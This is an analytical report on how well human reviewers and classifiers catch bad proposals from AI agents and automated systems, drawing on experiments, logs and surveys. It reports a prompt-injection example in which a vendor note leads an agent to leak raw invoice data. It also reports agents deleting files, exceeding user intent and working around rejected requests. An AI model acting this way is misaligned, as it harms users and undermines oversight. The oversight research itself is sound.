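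Time pressure makes this worse. Olson's review of earlier research found that hurried people use less of the available information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. A hurried reviewer would probably check only the most prominent item on a card.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) also reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, and is not quite what theories of automation bias would suggest. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well, and so had weaker expectations to compare with what it did.

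The experiments also varied whether the display presented clearances as text or graphics, but Olson does not list display design among the factors that contributed to poor detection. In contrast, Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, found that airline pilots detected errors best when they saw the clearance as a graphic. In a simulator, the pilots received acceptable clearances mixed with flawed ones that routed the aircraft into bad weather, toward the wrong destination, through the wrong approach point or along an illogical path.

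Hahn and Hansman also compared clearances that pilots typed into the computer with clearances that the computer loaded itself, as it would in a pre-staged action. Pilots seemed to detect more errors when the computer loaded the clearance, possibly because they had more attention left for where it would take them. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, where six pilots received 60 flawed clearances, automation saved time but may have reduced error detection. That experiment was too small to establish a trend, and it changed the display along with the level of automation.

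The later work by Olson and Sarter found that pilots were less likely to notice at least one kind of error, a "descent" to an altitude above them, when the system loaded clearances automatically. Olson reports that when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some pilots reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly.

These results may be compatible. A pilot who has to enter a new altitude probably looks at the current one, and so notices if the new one is wrong. Entering a route by hand does little to reveal that it leads into a storm, and a pilot with less typing to do has more time to look at the weather. If so, preparing an action in advance makes it harder to catch errors that a pilot might notice while entering it, but easier to catch errors that show up only in the outcome. Hahn and Hansman came to a similar view during their experiment. They had expected detection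 to depend on how many times a pilot reviewed a clearance, but concluded that the type of review mattered more.

Olson and Sarter's participants were qualified pilots doing a familiar job, so inexperience cannot explain what they missed. Every descent contained a conflict, far more often than in normal flying. This should have raised detection, since pilots who had already found two or three conflicts would presumably look harder for the next. But the experiment lacked some protections of a real flight, where a controller may notice on radar that an aircraft is climbing when it should descend.

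### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which they used Claude Code in a specially built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior was under study.

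Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The classifier that reviews actions before they run in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other let through, so readers can work out the rest of the table by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
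| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both the classifier and a person, 943 (89.6%) would have been stopped, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting the others. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier probably looked harmless to people too, which is the correlated-noise problem that limits a second judge.

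Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, rejecting about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce that decline, but so might differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If the fastest clickers also got through the most prompts, the late group would contain more careless testers, and the rate would drop even if nobody's attention had faded.

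Even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the command. Habituation within the session can explain why the rate fell from 17% to 5%, but not why it started at only 17%. Shorter shifts would therefore have left most of the problem. The testers may have learned to click through prompts long before the study, as almost everyone who uses a computer has.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The article does not list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier rejected in the study. The missing rejection counts matter more, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. If the testers rejected about 3% of routine prompts, as Claude Code users do in ordinary use, their sensitivity would be about 0.8, well below the value of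 2 in the signal detection example.

The testers also had little reason to care. They were working in someone else's test environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. A tester might have read the command, recognized the danger and approved it because it was only a test. In the vendor's record, that click would look the same as one from a tester who had not read the command. Testers may also have wanted to finish the coding task, which they believed the study was about.

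Each tester saw only one seeded test, so the 13.6% result gives little information about any individual. It could arise if about one tester in seven checked every prompt and the rest checked none, or if every tester checked about one prompt in seven. An employer could address the first situation by choosing reviewers carefully, but in the second it would have to change the prompt or the workload. If the early and late groups were alike, the decline over the session suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

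A sample of this size would normally put the catch rate within about two percentage points of the true rate for similar people in similar conditions, so chance is not much of a worry. Even if testers with something to lose had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed most of them, and the classifier would still have caught more than twice as many as they did. The observed catch rate of 13.6% is less than half the 30% at which the release step broke even in the earlier cost example.

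### Doctors' drafts

Doctors who answer patients' online messages now often start from an AI draft, which they can edit or send as is. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 fictitious patient messages with prepared replies. According to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, and four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Some errors were factual mistakes and others were omissions that could have harmed the patient.

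According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician "sent" at least one reply that contained an error.

The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. For any given error, seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent the draft unedited, while 13 to 15 left the error in. So four to eight physicians edited the reply and still missed the mistake. A clinic that counted edits as evidence of review would have assumed they had checked the draft, though they may have been adjusting the tone.

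Three-quarters of the physicians considered the AI drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The easier work may partly explain the missed errors. A physician writing from scratch has to decide what the patient needs to know, but one who reads a fluent draft in full may see nothing that obviously needs fixing and not ask what is missing.

This is a small simulation, and the physicians may take more care with patients they know. It is still useful because the physicians were experts in the subject they were reviewing, unlike an office worker judging a raw computer command, and most of them released a reply with a planted error anyway.

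### Decisions to kill

Experiments on machine advice about targets mostly measure whether people change their minds, so they don't give a catch rate in the strict sense. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill. An artificial agent then gave its opinion, sometimes disagreeing at random. Participants reversed their own identifications in response, even though the disagreement carried no information about the target.

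The advice was random, so it contained no information that could justify a reversal. Participants did not know this, though, and a sensible person may well follow an adviser she believes to be accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a recommendation can override a person's own evidence, but not how often people would follow a real targeting system, whose advice would usually be better than chance. It made no difference whether the agent was a robot in the room or a figure on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike agent modestly more than the least humanlike one.

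*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which people worked through military ethical dilemmas with an AI adviser, is more reassuring. Participants often questioned the machine's moral understanding, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are self-reported reasons, and people can honestly give reasons of their own even when a recommendation has shifted their judgment. Self-reports can also be wrong. For example, most of the physicians who called the AI drafts safe had just missed errors in them.

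Distrust seems to have some effect on behavior. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) measured how often people switched their answers on a national security task after seeing an algorithm's advice. Confidence in the particular algorithm had less effect on respondents who trusted AI less in general. If the same holds among military reviewers, officers who differ in their general trust in AI would need different amounts of persuading, even with the same screen and the same stated accuracy.

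### Approving each action or setting rules

Nearly all of these experiments used a consent design, so they cannot show whether another arrangement would have done better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements on the same proposals. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

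One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had escalated in advance, which included all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. They were then prompted only where their rule was "ask". Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

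| | Approve every action | Model escalates some | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including writing the rules |

The group that wrote rules did worst, which surprised Yan. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving those decisions for later, and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it. Participants may have approved so many because they took each prompt as a sign that their rules were working, and relaxed.

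The few firm standing rules blocked 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they settled (67%), while participants deciding at a prompt blocked 66 of the other 199 (33%). The people who wrote "never" were presumably more cautious to begin with, so the rules may account for only part of the difference. But when a decision is made in advance, nobody can click through it while busy with something else.

The second group's result is discouraging for the common remedy of having a model filter out harmless actions. The model removed eight harmless actions and no harmful ones, so 70% of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal, up from 39%. Participants in this group also had more time for each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. Yet they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than people who answered every prompt, and if anything slightly fewer. They may have assumed that the model had removed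 anything serious. Filtering might still help reviewers who face hundreds of prompts, because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much.

"Wrong" has a looser meaning in this experiment than in the others. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group approved and some participants surely thought was a good idea. Without that action, the first group's blocking rate rises from 60% to about 68%. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study, without random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writing group still differed reliably from the group that approved everything, but not from the second group.

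Yan did not include a veto design, and none of the other experiments described here tested the same proposals under consent and under veto. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had a veto interface, but it measured how long aircraft waited for their operator, with three people on each version. It is an open question whether reviewers catch more errors when an action goes ahead unless they stop it than when it waits for their approval. A countdown might focus a reviewer's attention, or it might encourage her to let the time run out without checking.

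### Showing the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried to raise the catch rate by changing what the reviewer sees. In their leading example, an agent reconciles supplier invoices for a user who says that the auditor may receive only summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

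Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but linked them in a statement of the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The fourth screen did not indicate whether the action broke the user's instruction.

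| Screen | Catch rate | Good requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 38.6 s |
| Instruction and consequence | 76% | 14% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Going from the log to the consequence statement added about 8 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero. Reviewers were probably faster with the statement than with the log, by about 5 seconds, but they took twice as long as with the short description.

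Because the study reports both missed bad requests and rejected good ones, signal detection theory can separate better judgment from greater suspicion. Sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence statement, and reviewers also became more willing to reject. If they had kept rejecting good requests at the original 8%, higher sensitivity alone would have raised the catch rate to about 65%, so better judgment accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain from 45% to 76%.

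The balance changes when bad requests are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, as in the earlier example, and reviewers keep the rates they showed in the experiment. Showing them the consequence statement instead of the short description would lead them to stop about 6 more wrong proposals, but also about 57 more good ones. If we treat the median review times as averages, total review time would rise from 4.5 hours to 9.2, an increase of about 45 minutes for each additional error caught. That extra time is worth spending on strikes or large payments, but not on most file edits.

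The consequence statement did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the log. These are the cases where reviewers would most want help. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software that would produce these statements raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge 6, and missed 7. In those seven cases, a reviewer who relied on the statement might be worse off than one with only a log, because the false statement would look as certain as a correct one. Hossain and colleagues say that the next study should show people deliberately wrong statements and count how many they catch. They also cite an experiment in which a display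 helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but also raised their false confidence.

### Judging before seeing the proposal

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before they see the machine's suggestion. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a design feature that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such features can reduce overreliance on AI. A reviewer who has already written "reset the password" will at least notice if the card recommends something else.

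However, participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study made an identification before the agent disagreed with them, and they still reversed it. A first judgment seems to give little protection if the reviewer can revise it after seeing the machine's answer. The procedure described earlier avoids this by using a rule to combine the two judgments afterwards. A release queue could do something similar by sending every disagreement to a second reviewer.

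Judging first would also take up most of the 10 minutes that the laptop analyst's prepared card saved her. A security team could limit the lost time by asking reviewers to judge first on only one proposal in ten, chosen at random. This would also let the team track how often its reviewers and its software disagree.

### Confirming midway

Designers also have to decide how often an agent should stop for approval during a long task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling in spreadsheets. Seven disliked checking only at the end, by which point an early mistake could have wasted the whole run. One participant said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task themselves.

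Participants tended to handle errors in the same order. They checked whether the result was right, read the record from the beginning to find where it had gone wrong, corrected the faulty step, and had the agent redo everything after it. Zhou and colleagues based their model on this sequence. It chooses the confirmation points that minimize the expected time to a correct result.

A simplified version with invented figures shows the trade-off. An agent performs 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 1% chance of going wrong. Each confirmation takes the user 10 seconds. After an error, the agent repeats the work from the faulty step to the point where the user checked.

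| When the user confirms | Time spent confirming | Expected time repeating work | Total added to the 10-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 300 s | 6 s | 306 s |
| After every 10 steps | 30 s | 32 s | 62 s |
| Only at the end | 10 s | 85 s | 95 s |

The best interval follows from a short calculation. If the user confirms every k steps and each confirmation takes c seconds, confirming adds c/k seconds per step. An error falls on average about halfway between two confirmations, so with error probability p and step length s, repeated work adds about p × s × k/2 seconds per step. The sum is smallest when

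k = √(2c / (p × s)),

which is 10 in this example. The real saving from confirming midway would be larger than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the diagnosis, and a user who checks only at the end has a longer record to read.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, both with confirmation only at the end and with confirmations scheduled by the model. The model's schedule cut average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred it. Confirming midway is therefore one of the few changes to a release step that save time overall, at least compared with confirming only at the end.

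The experiment measured time and preference, so it does not show whether people caught more errors. The calculation also assumes that users find an error when asked to check. At a catch rate of 13.6%, they would approve most midway confirmations without noticing the error, and the agent would keep building on it. The model includes only time, which makes sense when the agent can redo a step. If step 12 sends a payment, the user has to check before that step, even if the schedule puts the confirmation elsewhere.

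The formula also implies that better agents should ask less often. If errors become a quarter as frequent, the best interval doubles. The person confirming then has more steps to check each time and usually finds no errors, which makes it harder to stay alert.

### Catch rates and trained crews

The table gives catch rates from the experiments that measured them, along with the share of proposals that were wrong.

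| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of proposals that were wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and Sarter | 30 Boeing 757 pilots | One conflict in each of eight descents | Conflicts often missed, most of all under time pressure |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt in a session | 13.6% overall, about 5% after 50 or more prompts |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | 22% | 25% to 35%, depending on the error |
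| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | 39% | 40% to 60%, depending on the design |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |

Among the experiments that report a percentage, the catch rate rises with the share of wrong proposals, as signal detection theory predicts. The experiments differ in so many other ways that the pattern may be partly a coincidence. If it is real, the higher catch rates in the table come from conditions that few working queues share. A reviewer whose software errs once in a thousand proposals would work in conditions closer to those of Anthropic's testers than to those of Hossain's volunteers.

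Missile crews and targeting cells have far more at stake than any of these participants, so they should be more careful. They also train for the task, often work in pairs, and may have to answer for a mistake in court. Training may protect them less than hoped, though, since the Boeing pilots were qualified on their aircraft and still often missed the conflicts.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Most participants had no time limit, and Hossain's volunteers, who did best with the fullest evidence, took about half a minute per decision. A crew under attack may have less time than that, and delay may lead to deaths on its own side. High stakes can also make people reluctant to reject a warning, because an officer who rejects a true one may lose the battery. Denying a harmless request in an office causes only minor inconvenience.

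A crew's catch rate also depends on which errors the software makes. Experimenters plant mistakes that a careful reader of the screen could find, because an undetectable mistake would not test whether people check. If a radar track carries the wrong identification and every display draws on that track, even a crew that checks everything it can see will release the missile.

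## Approval logs, time records and surveys from systems in use

An organization that runs a release step usually knows only what its reviewers approved, how long they took, and what they say when asked. Unlike most experiments, these records cover people doing their own work with real stakes, but they seldom show which proposals were wrong.

### What Claude Code users approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. Earlier that year the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

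The 97% approval rate cannot establish that many users click without looking, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and may be right. As with the three analysts in the earlier example, careful review could produce the same rate. If users should refuse 3 of every 100 prompts, a reviewer who reads every prompt and judges each one correctly also approves 97%.

A reviewer can't catch more wrong proposals than she rejects, so her catch rate is at most the share of proposals rejected divided by the share that were wrong. If 3% were rejected and 10% were wrong, she caught at most 30% of the wrong ones. If only 3% were wrong, any catch rate is possible. An approval rate is therefore informative only after someone has counted the wrong proposals in another way. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands or its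 users may have become less careful.

The 97% figure also leaves out many of the least careful users. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Someone inclined to approve everything has good reason to switch the prompts off, and their approvals then aren't counted. The people still answering prompts are probably more careful than average, so 97% is a little more worrying than it looks.

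As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command for a general programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a Python script can do nearly anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows nearly anything.

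Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. The same people do push back on some proposals, then, but this doesn't mean that they check plans thirteen times as well as they check commands. To approve a command, a user decides whether one step is acceptable, which it usually is, while to approve a plan she decides whether it is what she wants and how she wants it done. She can easily have a preference the agent did not guess, and users often send a plan back just to add a detail. The plan also arrives when the agent has stopped and the user has a decision to make, whereas command prompts interrupt her while she is doing something else.

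### Harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

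These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of harm in an ordinary session. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ran a million sessions in each mode and that the safety systems flagged 10,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 630 of those did serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 30,000 of the auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and do more, 2.4% of them would be 720, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The numbers would be equal if the systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If they flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures imply. Anthropic does not report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

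Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might well switch to manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and harm of severity 7 tends to happen in live systems. That would make manual approval look worse than it is.

Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have reached a person, because so many users have rules that let commands run without approval. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Part of the gap between the modes may therefore come from these rules and not from careless reading. An organization choosing between the modes as people really use them should count the effect of the rules, but that effect is not evidence of whether reviewers check the commands they do see.

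The grading may also favor auto mode. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's errors it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A model that grades how explicitly the user asked could make the same mistake, and the session would be left out of the 2.4%.

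In tests with known answers, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. This gives a sensitivity of about 3.6, compared with roughly 0.8 for the paid testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

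When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that people who carefully approve every action would arguably be worse off with it, but justified the change by how typical users behave. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already set another default. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, at a point when something has probably gone wrong in the session.

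At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include an action that the classifier denied. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but a denial rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one wrong denial. Gusto's figure could therefore arise even if the classifier had never stopped a dangerous action there.

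Anthropic provides little information on how much delay auto mode removes. People who use auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because productive or enthusiastic programmers switched first.

### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Time records can show that a reviewer approved an action too quickly to have read it, which approval rates cannot show. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews to report how the US health insurer Cigna denied claims. Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment acceptable. If it isn't, the system prepares a denial and a Cigna doctor signs it. The release step exists partly because laws and regulations in many states require a doctor's review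 before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took about 10 seconds.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which had 41 weekdays. If she had spent eight hours on claims every weekday, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each. This upper limit depends only on the count, so it holds even if the 1.2-second figure is wrong.

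Cigna calls the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. Cigna says the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

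Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, which is compatible with Cigna's account. A doctor who compares a procedure code with a diagnosis code repeats the comparison the software has just made, and she will rarely disagree with it. Her screen will not show whether the list is too narrow or whether the patient's history justifies the test.

One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer who read his medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

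The low cost of releasing denials also made it worthwhile to prepare them for small claims. According to former executives, processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than a real review would have cost. Spending 10 minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

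Patient complaints are a poor measure of how many denials were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 50 of 1,000 patients appeal and 30 win, at least 3% of the denials were wrong, but the true share could in principle be as high as 98% because nobody has examined the other 950.

No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was good enough. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge dismissed their main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) go forward, given Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. A third plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving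 two. Under an *Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that both sides proposed that month, the plaintiffs would have until 29 October to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The trial is currently scheduled for the end of November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may settle the dispute over the 1.2 seconds. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

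### Twenty seconds, and one click against a written reason

The evidence about time is weaker in the best-known military case. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to the officers, it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, and a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a marked person before authorizing a strike, much of it confirming that the target was a man. They also said that a check of a sample had found about 10% of the markings to be wrong.

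If that account is accurate, the review could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but almost none of the men marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from memory, and a log of when each reviewer opened and approved each file would be much better evidence.

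A hurried reviewer can still do a useful check if she has one specific thing to look for. A pilot needs only a second or two to compare a new altitude with the current one. But 20 seconds, or the 45 seconds per approval that an American officer estimated for Maven, is too short for anyone to learn from a person's file whether the intelligence in it is true.

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do next in a case. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials who reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country have to tick boxes and write an explanation, while those who accept it click a button and give no reason. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based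 way to prioritize work, with a person responsible for every decision.

An official in real doubt can therefore save effort by agreeing. In signal detection theory, the extra work of rejecting raises the level of suspicion at which she rejects, so she approves more wrong recommendations even if she judges them as well as before. The rule also means that an auditor can later read why officials disagreed with the tool but not why they agreed. The invented security playbook described earlier has the same flaw, since it asks the analyst for a reason only when she rejects. A designer could remove most of the bias by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of approvals.

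### Why people stop reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees gave several reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring once the same kinds of request kept coming, and said there were too many to go through anyway. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading none of what the agent wrote and only testing whether it worked.

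Not all of these reasons suggest carelessness. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could do little damage. In addition, 73.9% of respondents said they manually review the agent's changes, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. These users may be checking after the action instead of before it. That is reasonable for file edits that are easy to undo, but it is too late to stop an email from being sent.

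People's accounts of their own behavior should be discounted somewhat. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, so their sample probably contains more people with strong opinions about permissions than usual. Nearly half said they read prompts carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command. Stated limits also differ from actual settings. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, yet a rule that lets every Python command run would normally let an agent read any file its user can read. The survey respondents and the people who set such rules are different groups, so this is only a hint that users don't realize how much their rules allow.

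Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or hurry, and that a system should not treat it as a lasting preference. This supports the earlier objection to systems that use past approvals to learn which prompts to drop.

Logged rejections can also mislead. One interviewee rejected several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach still respected the rejections. In a log, each rejection would count as a success for the reviewer, even if the agent achieved the same result with a different command.

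### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. They traced each report to one or more causes in the model, the software around it, or the user's review.

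User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had turned on a mode that approves everything without asking, commonly called YOLO mode. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the user who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Training reviewers to read prompts more carefully would do little about such cases, because the prompts lack the information they need.

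The figures cannot show how often prompts fail, because people report damage and a user who refuses a dangerous command usually has nothing to report. The 80 cases also provide little evidence about the quality of human review, since no human reviewed anything. They do show that people may remove a release step that annoys them enough.

The study also weakens the case for checking afterwards. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, the user lost at least some of them for good. About 42% of the reports of real or demonstrated harm concerned files outside the project the agent was working on, which programmers' version histories often don't cover. In 10% of the reports that made clear when users noticed the damage, they noticed it only later.

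Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, a file system that lets the user approve effects instead of commands, which answers the complaint about uninformative prompts. The agent runs its commands freely, but its changes stay in a separate layer until the user has seen a list of the affected files and accepted them. The system asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, and the changes waited for the user's decision. A user might easily make the same mistake, since the remaining changes are the ones that look legitimate.

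### How to measure checking

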